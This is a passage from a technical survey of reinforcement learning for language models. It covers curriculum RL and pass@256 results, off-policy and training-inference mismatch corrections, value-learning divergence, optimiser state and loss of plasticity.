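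Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make the claim in their title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Each round of their method starts by measuring how many attempts, up to 256, the model needs to solve each problem. A teacher then writes solutions to ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it hasn't solved at all. After supervised training on these solutions, the model trains with GRPO on a suitable range of problems. They ran three rounds with each of five models.

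On average, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the trained models left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must have failed on 38 that the base models had solved. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a problem with a 0.001 probability of success per attempt has a 23 per cent chance of being solved in 256 attempts.

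The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues had already found that solutions from a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues use such solutions in every round. The main comparison in Cai and colleagues' paper introduces the teacher and the curriculum together, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether a model can achieve these gains from its own samples alone.

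In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 on all three benchmarks for a Llama model but raised it on all three for Qwen3-8B. This counts against a general rule that such training narrows the range of problems a model can solve. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's pass@256 rose from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, slightly more than with the curriculum.

Some starting scores are suspiciously low, however. A Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved only 15 per cent of problems on the MATH500 benchmark in a single attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 50 per cent. The test conditions, such as the prompt or a limit on response length, may have lowered its score. If so, part of the improvement could come from adapting to those conditions rather than from learning to solve harder problems.

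The graph experiments are better evidence that a model can extend the range of problems it can solve using only its own samples, because no teacher wrote solutions for it. But they use an artificial task, and nobody has shown how often this happens in mathematics or programming. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might give different results.

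### Supervised learning on optimised data

A different diagnosis is that good data is easy to learn from but hard to find. In the blog post *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) describe reinforcement learning as a search for both a good policy and good data to train it on.

Let $q$ be any distribution over rollouts from which we might train, and let the rewards be non-negative. We can multiply and divide by $q$ inside the expected reward $J$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

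$$\log J=\log\sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\ \ge\ \sum_\tau q(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

Separating the logarithm gives

$$\log J\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_q[\log R]-\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)$$

Good data should therefore have high rewards while staying close to what the policy already produces. An algorithm can alternate between improving $q$ and improving $\pi$. For a fixed $q$, only the term $\mathbb{E}_q[\log\pi_\theta(\tau)]$ in the bound depends on the policy's parameters, and maximising it is ordinary supervised learning on rollouts from $q$.

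For a fixed policy, the best data distribution is

$$q^\star(\tau)=\frac{\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{J}$$

and the bound is then exact. If the reward is always 0 or 1, $q^\star$ consists of the policy's own correct responses, in the proportions in which it produces them. A gradient step on these data follows $\nabla J/J$, which is the gradient of $\log J$ that MaxRL estimates.

This removes the factor $J$ that slows down ordinary policy gradients, but successes are no easier to find. If one response in a hundred is correct, the learner needs a hundred attempts on average to get one example from $q^\star$. The KL divergence between $q^\star$ and the policy is then $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, which is the information gained by learning that a response is correct. If one response in a million is correct, the supervised step is no harder, but each example takes a million attempts on average.

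Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that getting good data is difficult. They describe several ways to do it, such as running a noisier version of the policy and keeping the best 10 per cent of rollouts, or weighting old rollouts based on their rewards. Neither helps if every rollout gets zero reward, because there is no best 10 per cent and every weight is zero.

Relabelling can turn failures into useful data. If a robot tries to reach one place but ends up in another, its rollout is a successful example of reaching the second place. A policy that takes the goal as an input can train on that example with ordinary supervised learning. Eysenbach and colleagues report that repeating this process can teach a policy from scratch without expert data. But relabelling requires failures that count as successes at some other useful task, and a wrong proof is rarely a correct proof of something else.

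The separation also allows $q$ to come from elsewhere, such as a teacher or a person. If $q$ puts all its probability on a single human-written solution with a reward of 1, the bound guarantees only that the model's success probability is at least its probability of writing that exact solution. That probability may be extremely small, but supervised training can raise it without waiting for the model to succeed by itself.

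Even with good data, each supervised step changes the policy, which usually changes the next data distribution $q$. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this repeated supervised learning may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed data set.

Theoretical work also often separates finding good data from learning from it. According to *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a learner that knows only a set of candidate policies can't in general find a good exploratory distribution efficiently, even if one exists. Theorists therefore often assume that the learner can start rollouts from states drawn from such a distribution. Even with this assumption, the classical guarantees require that for every policy in the set, the set also contains the policy that always takes the action with the highest value under the original policy. It is still an open problem whether the set only needs to contain an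 optimal policy.

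## Training on samples from an older policy

Strictly on-policy training needs a new batch of rollouts after every update, which is slow for language models. A model writes one token at a time, and if training waits for a complete batch, much of the hardware sits idle until the slowest response finishes. The wait can be much longer with agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) trained groups of cooperating agents on episodes that lasted more than five hours. Generation and training also usually run on separate software, so the new weights must be copied across after every update.

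Developers therefore use each batch for several updates, or keep generating samples with out-of-date weights. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) generated new rollouts only four times over 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 times in standard GRPO. Training ran about 1.5 times as fast on average, and four of their five models did at least as well on mathematics as with standard GRPO. But they first had to change the loss to prevent a collapse.

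### Importance weights

Suppose that an old policy $q$ produced the rollouts and that we want the gradient for the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_z q(z)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z)}{q(z)}\,r(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[w(z)\,r(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $w(z)=\pi_\theta(z)/q(z)$ is the importance weight. A response that has become twice as likely since $q$ produced it counts double. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ can produce every response that $\pi_\theta$ can.

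A response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If every token is 1.001 times as likely under the current policy, the weight is about 2.7 for a response of 1,000 tokens and about 21,900 for one of 10,000. Since the weights average 1 under $q$, a weight that large can occur at most once in 21,900 responses on average. Most batches contain no such response, and when a batch does contain one, that response dominates the others.

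In a real response, some ratios are above 1 and others below. Suppose their logarithms are independent across tokens and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. The effective sample size, $1/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$, is roughly the share of the batch that contributes to the estimate. It would be 41 per cent for responses of 1,000 tokens and 0.012 per cent for responses of 10,000.

Most algorithms avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. This corrects for how often the current policy would choose the token, but not for how often the policy would write the text before that token. If the first 999 ratios are all 1.001, the correct weight for the next token includes a factor of 2.7 that token-level weighting leaves out. The surrogate objective in the two-door example had the same fault, because it used the old policy's visits to the second door.

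### PPO's clipped objective

PPO adds a limit to the token ratio. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits by the nearest limit. With the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

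At the first update on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Later updates change the ratios. For a token with an advantage of 1, the objective equals $\rho$ until the ratio reaches 1.2 and then stays at 1.2, so the token's term stops contributing a gradient that makes it more likely. For a token with an advantage of $-1$, the objective stays at $-0.8$ once the ratio falls below 0.8, so the term stops contributing a gradient that makes the token less likely.

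Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. If a good token's ratio has fallen to 0.5, the unclipped value of 0.5 is smaller than the clipped value of 0.8, so PPO uses the unclipped value, whose gradient still raises the token's probability. If a bad token's ratio has risen to 5, the objective is $-5$, and the token gets five times the usual weight. Some implementations drop such tokens once the ratio exceeds 3.

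PPO accepts bias in exchange for lower variance. Suppose a good token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.3. The token makes up 1 per cent of the old samples, and weighting each of its samples by 0.3/0.01 = 30 corrects for this on average. But the standard deviation of a single old sample's contribution is about 3, ten times its mean. PPO removes this noise by giving the token's samples no gradient, even though the true gradient would still make the token more likely.

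### Three sources of mismatch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, describe three ways in which the training data for a language model can become off-policy:

- **Several updates on one batch.** Developers often split a large batch of rollouts into parts and update the policy after each part, so the later parts come from an older policy.
- **Asynchronous generation.** Generation and training run at the same time, and the generating software uses weights from several updates ago.
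- **Numerical differences.** Even with identical weights, the generating and training software can give the same token different probabilities.

Numerical differences arise because computers round results, which makes the order of operations matter. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where $(0.5+0.5)+2$ is 3 but $0.5+(0.5+2)$ is 2. Developers also often quantise the generating model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and time.

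One can measure numerical error separately from staleness by running the training software once more with the old weights. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the resulting distribution, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{q}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}+\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{q}$$

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call the two parts the policy lag and the numerical discrepancy. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gives it 0.51 with the same weights, and later updates raise this to 0.60. The full ratio is 1.2 (0.60/0.50), which is the product of a numerical factor of 1.02 (0.51/0.50) and a lag factor of about 1.18 (0.60/0.51). In their experiments, the numerical discrepancy of an 8-bit generator stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout training, while the lag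 of a generator that they never refreshed grew about a hundredfold.

### Experiments with outdated weights

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using batches of 2,048 rollouts. With one update per batch, the model's best accuracy was 77.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 65.2 per cent on AIME 2025. With four updates per batch, those figures fell to 62.2 and 50.8 per cent. Staleness may not explain the whole drop, because each update also used a smaller part of the batch, which makes the gradient noisier. The model is also a mixture of experts, which routes each token to a few of its many subnetworks, so a small weight change can send a token to different ones.

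Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1,024 updates per batch. They found that under PPO's usual limits on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, accuracy leveled off at a low value because more and more tokens fell outside the limits. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, tokens from below-average responses had become extremely unlikely, some with ratios under 0.0001.

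Removing only the extremely unlikely tokens from the update didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did. The current policy almost never writes the text leading up to those later tokens, so a later token whose own ratio is 0.9 should have a weight below 0.0001, but token-level weighting gives it 0.9. The final method discards any below-average response that contains an extremely unlikely token.

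How far a policy moves depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both while training Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH problems. They refreshed the generator's weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates and added no special correction for staleness. The table shows the number of updates after which training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

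| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate. Every run with a product of at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with a product of at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. Among the runs that collapsed, the time until collapse depended only on the learning rate. Lowering the learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and a long period of rising reward doesn't show that a run is stable.

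These times are coarse because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only at a refresh, and they ran most settings only once. With Qwen3-8B and a refresh every 16 updates, the collapse times were again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but were twice as long.

### Experiments with identical weights

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) wrote generation software that reproduces the training software's probabilities bit for bit, to isolate numerical differences. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used generation program, by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics with REINFORCE. They updated the model once per batch, so no rollouts were stale.

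With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the matched software, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score 0.534. In a smaller model trained with GRPO, the average difference in log-probability was tiny, but for a few tokens it was close to 1.

Marek and Ryabinin found the base version of the same model more robust. It trained stably for 800 steps with an 8-bit generator and no correction, but training collapsed within 200 steps when they also stored the model's memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits. They suggest that the errors accumulate, so a mild mismatch takes longer to visibly affect training. Response length may also matter, since they used short sequences while Zhong and colleagues allowed up to 20,480 tokens.

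### How a biased update feeds the next batch

Suppose every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. On-policy, the average update is zero. Now suppose the training software gives a token a probability of 0.50, but rounding in the generating software always lowers the token's logit by 0.08, so that software produces it only 48 per cent of the time. Without a baseline, the average gradient for the token's logit is $0.48-0.50=-0.02$, so training lowers the token's probability towards 0.48.

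If the generator were fixed, training would stop there. But once the generator receives the new weights, rounding lowers the logit again, and it produces the token only 46 per cent of the time. If each round of training matched the generator exactly, the token's probability would be below 2 per cent after 50 rounds, even though no reward favoured another token.

Marek and Ryabinin call this pull towards the generator "drift". Subtracting the group mean in GRPO doesn't remove it, because the advantages average to zero over a whole group but not over the possible continuations of each partial response. A promising start has a positive expected advantage, which pulls the policy towards the generator, while a start that contains a mistake pushes the policy away from it.

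Drift would explain why supervised training on another model's responses is stable despite a much larger mismatch. The other model stays fixed, while in reinforcement learning the generator changes with the policy. Marek and Ryabinin tested this on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They slightly altered the weights of the copy of Qwen3-1.7B that generated the responses, and used rewards of 1 and 0. Training was stable when they never updated the generator. When they updated it after every step, these rewards gave the least stable training of the three reward schemes they tried.

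The proposed remedy, score centering, subtracts the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the generator's next-token distribution, which is $-0.02$ in the example. It uses no importance weights. Under the most severe quantisation tested, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 30 per cent training accuracy with score centering, 12 per cent with truncated importance weights, and less than 5 per cent with every other method. This is good evidence that drift caused most of the damage under that quantisation.

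The error from sampling with old weights is zero just after the generator is refreshed with the current weights, and it grows as the policy moves away from the generator. This creates feedback if the resulting bias pushes the policy further in the same direction, because the next error is then larger. Li and colleagues found that with score centering and a generator that they never refreshed, the bias grew in proportion to the distance the policy had moved. A refresh resets the error but doesn't undo the changes already made to the policy. Song and colleagues attribute the collapses they report to a push that keeps the same direction from one refresh to the next, but their model assumes that the direction persists.

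### What the remedies fix

A correction that works for stale weights can fail for numerical error, and vice versa. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown for 40 steps, either with an 8-bit generator or with one that kept its initial weights. The model solved 8.2 per cent of the test problems before training and 46.5 per cent after on-policy training.

| Correction | 8-bit generator | Generator never refreshed |
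|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncated weights and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, by contrast, PPO trained Qwen3-0.6B successfully when they refreshed the generator every 64 steps, but collapsed with an 8-bit generator. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the denominator of PPO's ratio. They used the policy from just before each batch, so clipping limited how far the policy moved within a batch but not the lag that had already built up. The ratio includes that lag if the denominator uses the generator's old weights. It still excludes the numerical error from the 8-bit generator if the training software recomputes the old probabilities, as is common.

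Using the generator's recorded probabilities includes the error in the ratio but doesn't fully solve the problem. When Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with their matched software. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 when they used the recorded probabilities and to almost zero when they used recomputed ones.

**Truncated weights** multiply each token's gradient by its probability ratio, capped at a value such as 2. They correct for lag and numerical error on most tokens and take little compute. But truncation reintroduces bias on the tokens whose probabilities have changed most, and token ratios still ignore the preceding text. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B without refreshing the generator, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11. From that step on, the model's results diverged far from those of on-policy training.

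**Sequence-level ratios** account for the preceding text, but multiplying all the token ratios together gives an extremely noisy result for long responses. The geometric mean of the token ratios doesn't grow with length, and in the earlier example it would be 1.001 at any length, but using it no longer gives an unbiased gradient. Developers can also reject whole responses with too much accumulated mismatch. Zhong and colleagues found that combining this with truncated token weights came close to the results of their matched software. However, rejection can also discard useful responses, and without matched software for comparison, developers have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error.

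**Matched numerics** remove the numerical discrepancy at its source, but they slow generation and take a lot of engineering, since the software has to fix the order of every calculation. They also don't address staleness. Score centering adds less overhead, increasing training time by less than 1 per cent in Marek and Ryabinin's tests, but it also needs importance weights when the generator is far behind the learner.

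**Bounded staleness** limits the lag by refreshing the generator more often, which requires more copying and possibly more waiting. Song and colleagues' results suggest that doubling the refresh interval requires roughly halving the learning rate. Li and colleagues instead refresh the generator whenever the effective sample size falls below one half, and also use clipping and centering. On Qwen3-1.7B, each run needed only one refresh in 40 steps, and accuracy reached 51.9 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent for on-policy training.

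Without the refresh, two of Li and colleagues' three runs ended with lower accuracy than they started with. The KL divergence from on-policy training still looked normal because it was measured on text that the initial model had written. The collapsed models had shifted towards tokens that the initial model gave a probability below 0.001. Weights, clipping and centering can't correct such a shift because they act only where the generator has produced samples.

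## Moving value targets and networks that stop adapting

Even with perfectly fresh samples, a learner that estimates values has to deal with targets that change as it trains. Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives the reward $r$ and reaches $s'$, the algorithm forms the target

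$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';w)$$

and changes the parameters $w$ by

$$\alpha\,\big[y-Q(s,a;w)\big]\,\nabla_w Q(s,a;w)$$

This update has the same form as a supervised learning step with label $y$ and squared error, except that $y$ depends on $w$ and can therefore change after the update. The gradient ignores this dependence. If a table stores a separate number for every state and action, changing one entry usually doesn't change its own target. But a network shares parameters between states, and consecutive states are often similar, so raising the estimate for $s$ tends to raise the estimate for $s'$ and therefore the target.

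### An estimate that raises its own target

Suppose state A always leads to state B, B ends the episode, and all rewards are zero. The learner has a single weight $w$ and estimates the value of A as $w$ and the value of B as $2w$. Both true values are zero, so $w=0$ is exactly right. Let the discount be 0.9 and the step size 0.1.

At A, the target is $0.9\times2w=1.8w$, which is $0.8w$ above the estimate. The update adds $0.08w$, so it multiplies $w$ by 1.08. Whenever the estimate for A rises, its target rises 1.8 times as much, so the estimate never catches up. After 100 updates at A alone, $w$ is about 2,200 times its starting value.

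At B, the target is 0 and the estimate is $2w$. Since the estimate changes twice as fast as $w$, the update subtracts $0.1\times2\times2w=0.4w$ from $w$. If the learner adds the updates for both states, $w$ changes by $0.08w-0.4w=-0.32w$. Each combined update multiplies $w$ by 0.68, so the estimates quickly approach zero.

The environment is the same in both cases, and there is no noise. Stability depends only on how often the learner updates each state. If a fraction $q$ of the updates are at A, the average change is

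$$0.1\,\big[0.8q-4(1-q)\big]\,w$$

which points away from zero when $q$ is above 5/6. A learner that updates every state it passes through can't reach that fraction, because every visit to A leads to a visit to B.

Q-learning can diverge when it learns from another policy's data. Suppose B offers two actions, one with an estimated value of $2w$ and the other with an estimate fixed at zero. While $w$ is positive, the maximum in A's target selects the $2w$ action. If the policy that collected the data chose this action in fewer than a fifth of its visits to B, the corrections are too rare to stop $w$ from growing. An agent that acted on its own estimates would keep choosing the overvalued action and learn that it yields no reward.

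### What on-policy sampling guarantees

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that on-policy sampling prevents this kind of divergence under certain conditions. They study temporal-difference learning, which uses bootstrapped targets to estimate the values of one fixed policy. Each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed state features, as in the example, where the feature is 1 for A and 2 for B. The weights converge with probability 1 if the learner updates along the states that the policy visits, the features are linearly independent, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as $1/t$.

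The proof compares two sets of value estimates. If we weight each state by how often the policy visits it, the difference between their bootstrapped targets is at most $\gamma$ times the difference between the estimates. Fitting the features to those targets with the same weighting can't increase the difference. Each round of fitting therefore brings the estimates closer to a single solution. With a different weighting, the fitting step can increase the difference by more than the discount reduces it.

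This can happen with any wrong weighting. For every sampling distribution that differs from the policy's own, there is an environment with the same visit frequencies, and a set of linear features, for which the method diverges. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's conference paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, states this result and also limits how wrong the final estimates can be:

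$$\|\hat v-v_\pi\|\le\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|v_{\text{best}}-v_\pi\|$$

Here $\hat v$ is the learned value function, $v_{\text{best}}$ is the closest one that the features can represent, and the distances weight each state by how often it is visited. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the method bootstraps. At $\lambda=0$ it uses the one-step target, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses only actual rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, the error can be up to ten times the smallest possible error at $\lambda=0$, but at most 1.9 times at $\lambda=0.9$. At $\lambda=1$ the method finds $v_{\text{best}}$.

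The theorem doesn't cover Q-learning with a neural network. It assumes a fixed policy and fixed features, but Q-learning changes its policy whenever a different action has the highest estimated value, and a network learns its own features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also construct a nonlinear approximator that diverges even with on-policy sampling. They call the example somewhat contrived and describe it as "a warning rather than a ban" on nonlinear methods.

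### Replay buffers and target networks

Deep Q-learning usually relies on two devices to slow these changes. One, a replay buffer, stores past transitions, and the learner trains on random samples from it. If the buffer holds a million transitions, a thousand new ones replace only 0.1 per cent of the data, so the training distribution changes slowly even if the policy changes abruptly. Random sampling also breaks up runs of nearly identical consecutive states. But most of the data come from older policies, so the guarantee for on-policy sampling no longer applies.

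Keeping good data in the buffer doesn't ensure that the agent learns from it. In an informal note, Berseth compared deep Q-learning agents with the best 5 per cent of the experience in their replay buffers. On several games the agents did much worse than that experience, and longer training did not close the gap. The best episodes may be partly due to luck, but the agent also did much worse than its best past episode in a deterministic version of Space Invaders.

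A target network is an older copy of the value network. The learner computes targets with the copy and refreshes it only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes. In the two-state example, suppose the learner updates only A and refreshes the copy every 100 updates. The target stays at 1.8 times the old weight, so $w$ grows by a factor of 1.8 over those 100 updates instead of 2,200. But $w$ grows by the same factor between each refresh and the next, so after ten refreshes it is about 360 times its starting value.

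If the learner updates A and B equally often, $w$ instead approaches 0.36 times its old value between refreshes. This factor still passes 1 at a sampling fraction of 5/6. In this example, the target network slows the divergence but doesn't change which sampling distributions cause it. Repeatedly retraining a bank's loan model has a similar structure, since each round fits data that the previous model helped produce.

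### Optimiser state from an earlier objective

A target network makes the targets change suddenly at each refresh, and the optimiser may not be ready for the change. The threefold oversized step mentioned earlier occurs because Adam's average of the gradient, with a decay rate $\beta_1=0.9$, adjusts much faster than its average of the squared gradient, with $\beta_2=0.999$. According to the formula that Ellis and colleagues derive, the step size $n$ updates after a very large increase in the gradient, relative to the intended size, is

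$$\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,n}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,n}}}$$

This is 3.2 for $n=1$, but the step size continues to rise and peaks at about 6.6 after a dozen updates.

Adam has a correction for a similar problem at the start of training, when both averages are zero. It divides each average by $1-\beta^t$, where $t$ counts the updates, but late in training this factor is close to 1, so the correction has almost no effect. Ellis and colleagues propose Adam-Rel, which resets $t$ to zero at every new objective but keeps the averages. After a very large increase in the gradient, the step size is 1. If the gradient doesn't change, the step starts at about a third of its normal size, falls to about 0.15 of it and then recovers.

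On ten Atari games, deep Q-learning reached 65.7 per cent of human performance with Adam-Rel and 28.8 per cent with ordinary Adam. Resetting the averages as well gave only 23.5 per cent, so the old averages contained useful information. With PPO, Adam-Rel did better than Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games.

Large gradient increases may not be the main reason for this improvement. Ellis and colleagues found that gradients rose by only about 29 per cent after each new batch during PPO training with Adam, far less than the theory assumes. Adam-Rel's temporarily smaller steps also act like a learning-rate schedule, which could help by itself.

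### Lasting damage from temporary changes

Igl and colleagues used supervised learning to test whether changing data can harm a network even without bootstrapping. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 2,500 passes through the data. They altered the training data and gradually undid the alteration over the first 1,000 passes, then used the full, correct data set for the last 1,500. The network couldn't influence this schedule, and its labels contained no value estimates.

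| Training data at the start | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full, correct data | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stayed the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small part of the data set | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks fit the training images almost perfectly, but those that started on altered data did worse on new images. The most harmful alteration was to train first on a narrow set of correctly labeled examples, much as an untrained agent first sees only the states near its starting point.

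Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned, even when better ones are available. They tested this by training networks on altered data, then on the correct data. Before the switch, they measured how useful the features were by retraining only the last layer on the correct data. The final network performed markedly worse when the earlier features allowed about 60 per cent accuracy, presumably because they were good enough for the network to keep, but features that allowed only about 30 per cent did little harm. Since networks with nearly useless features recovered, the results also suggest that the networks had not simply become unable to learn.

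Their remedy, ITER, regularly replaces the agent's network with a new one, which first learns to imitate the old network on current data without going through all the earlier changes. Agents with ITER did better on Multiroom, especially in layouts with more rooms. In the game Climber, ITER improved performance on unseen levels but not on the training levels, which fits the idea that the old network's features generalised badly. But training a new network to imitate an old one can improve generalisation even when the data never changed, so the benefit doesn't prove that changing data caused the original problem.

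Bootstrapping can add to the damage because early targets depend on the outputs of a network that has barely started learning. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Lyle (2022) attributes memorisation in deep reinforcement learning to the lack of structure in these early targets. Lyle also recommends training a new network to imitate the old one.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at fitting new data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling accuracy meant the network was losing its ability to learn. On early tasks, networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they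 did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

They then trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO to walk forwards. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot learned to walk under the initial friction but did worse after each change. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. In that run the environment was stationary, so any change in the data came from the agent itself.

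However, the walking experiment can't isolate the cause of the collapse. PPO also trains a value network, whose targets change, and a robot that walks badly collects less useful data. Dohare and colleagues also report that the agent both forgot a good policy and lost the ability to relearn it. The ImageNet experiment shows that changing data can cause plasticity loss without bootstrapping or feedback. One could estimate how much bootstrapping contributes by training the robot's value network on complete returns instead and checking whether the collapse comes later.

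Three changes inside the networks accompanied the loss:

- **Inactive units.** A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If this happens on every example, its gradient is also zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In a test with scrambled images of digits, up to a quarter of the units had died after 800 tasks.
- **Larger weights.** These can make the loss curve much more steeply in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.
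- **Redundant units.** Many units respond in nearly the same way, so the network starts each new task with fewer distinct features.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, helped in many cases. In the walking task, though, a penalty large enough to prevent the decline also kept the robot from finding better ways to walk. Dohare and colleagues had more success with continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a unit that contributes little to the next layer. The reset gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so it doesn't immediately change the network's output. On one image task, the method reset a unit in the last layer only about once every 200 updates. With slight L2 regularisation added, the robot kept improving throughout the experiment in which friction stayed constant.

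The optimiser also contributed to the collapse. Setting both of Adam's decay rates to 0.99 made PPO's failure less severe, because the two averages then adjust equally fast and a sudden large gradient can't produce an oversized step. Ellis and colleagues found no such benefit, but they trained for ordinary lengths of time, while Dohare and colleagues ran some experiments for up to 100 million steps. Standard Adam also left about 60 per cent of the units dead in the scrambled-digit test.

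### Plasticity in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. They trained the models on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how quickly the copy's error fell.

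All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest started to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The larger models improved at first because knowledge of other languages helped. For the model with 314 million parameters, average error during the test fell by more than 1.5 per cent before rising. The researchers reset the optimiser before every language, so outdated optimiser state can't have caused the decline.

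They estimate that the decline starts after

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

language blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by only about 77 per cent. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that this roughly agrees with Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. But the formula comes from only eight model sizes, and the largest was less than a third of that size.

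Plasticity can decline even when the data distribution doesn't change. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models also became slower at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model's performance fell below its initial level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. Changing data may therefore speed up a loss that long training causes anyway.

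The cause remains unclear. The 106-million-parameter model kept getting worse while its weights were shrinking, and the 53-million-parameter model improved while its weights were growing. More than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model eventually became nearly inactive. But the 12-million-parameter model declined the most, even though its share of inactive units stopped increasing after the fifth cycle. Some attention heads, the parts of the model that select which earlier tokens to use, began to focus on very few tokens or to spread their attention almost evenly, but these changes didn't consistently match the decline either.

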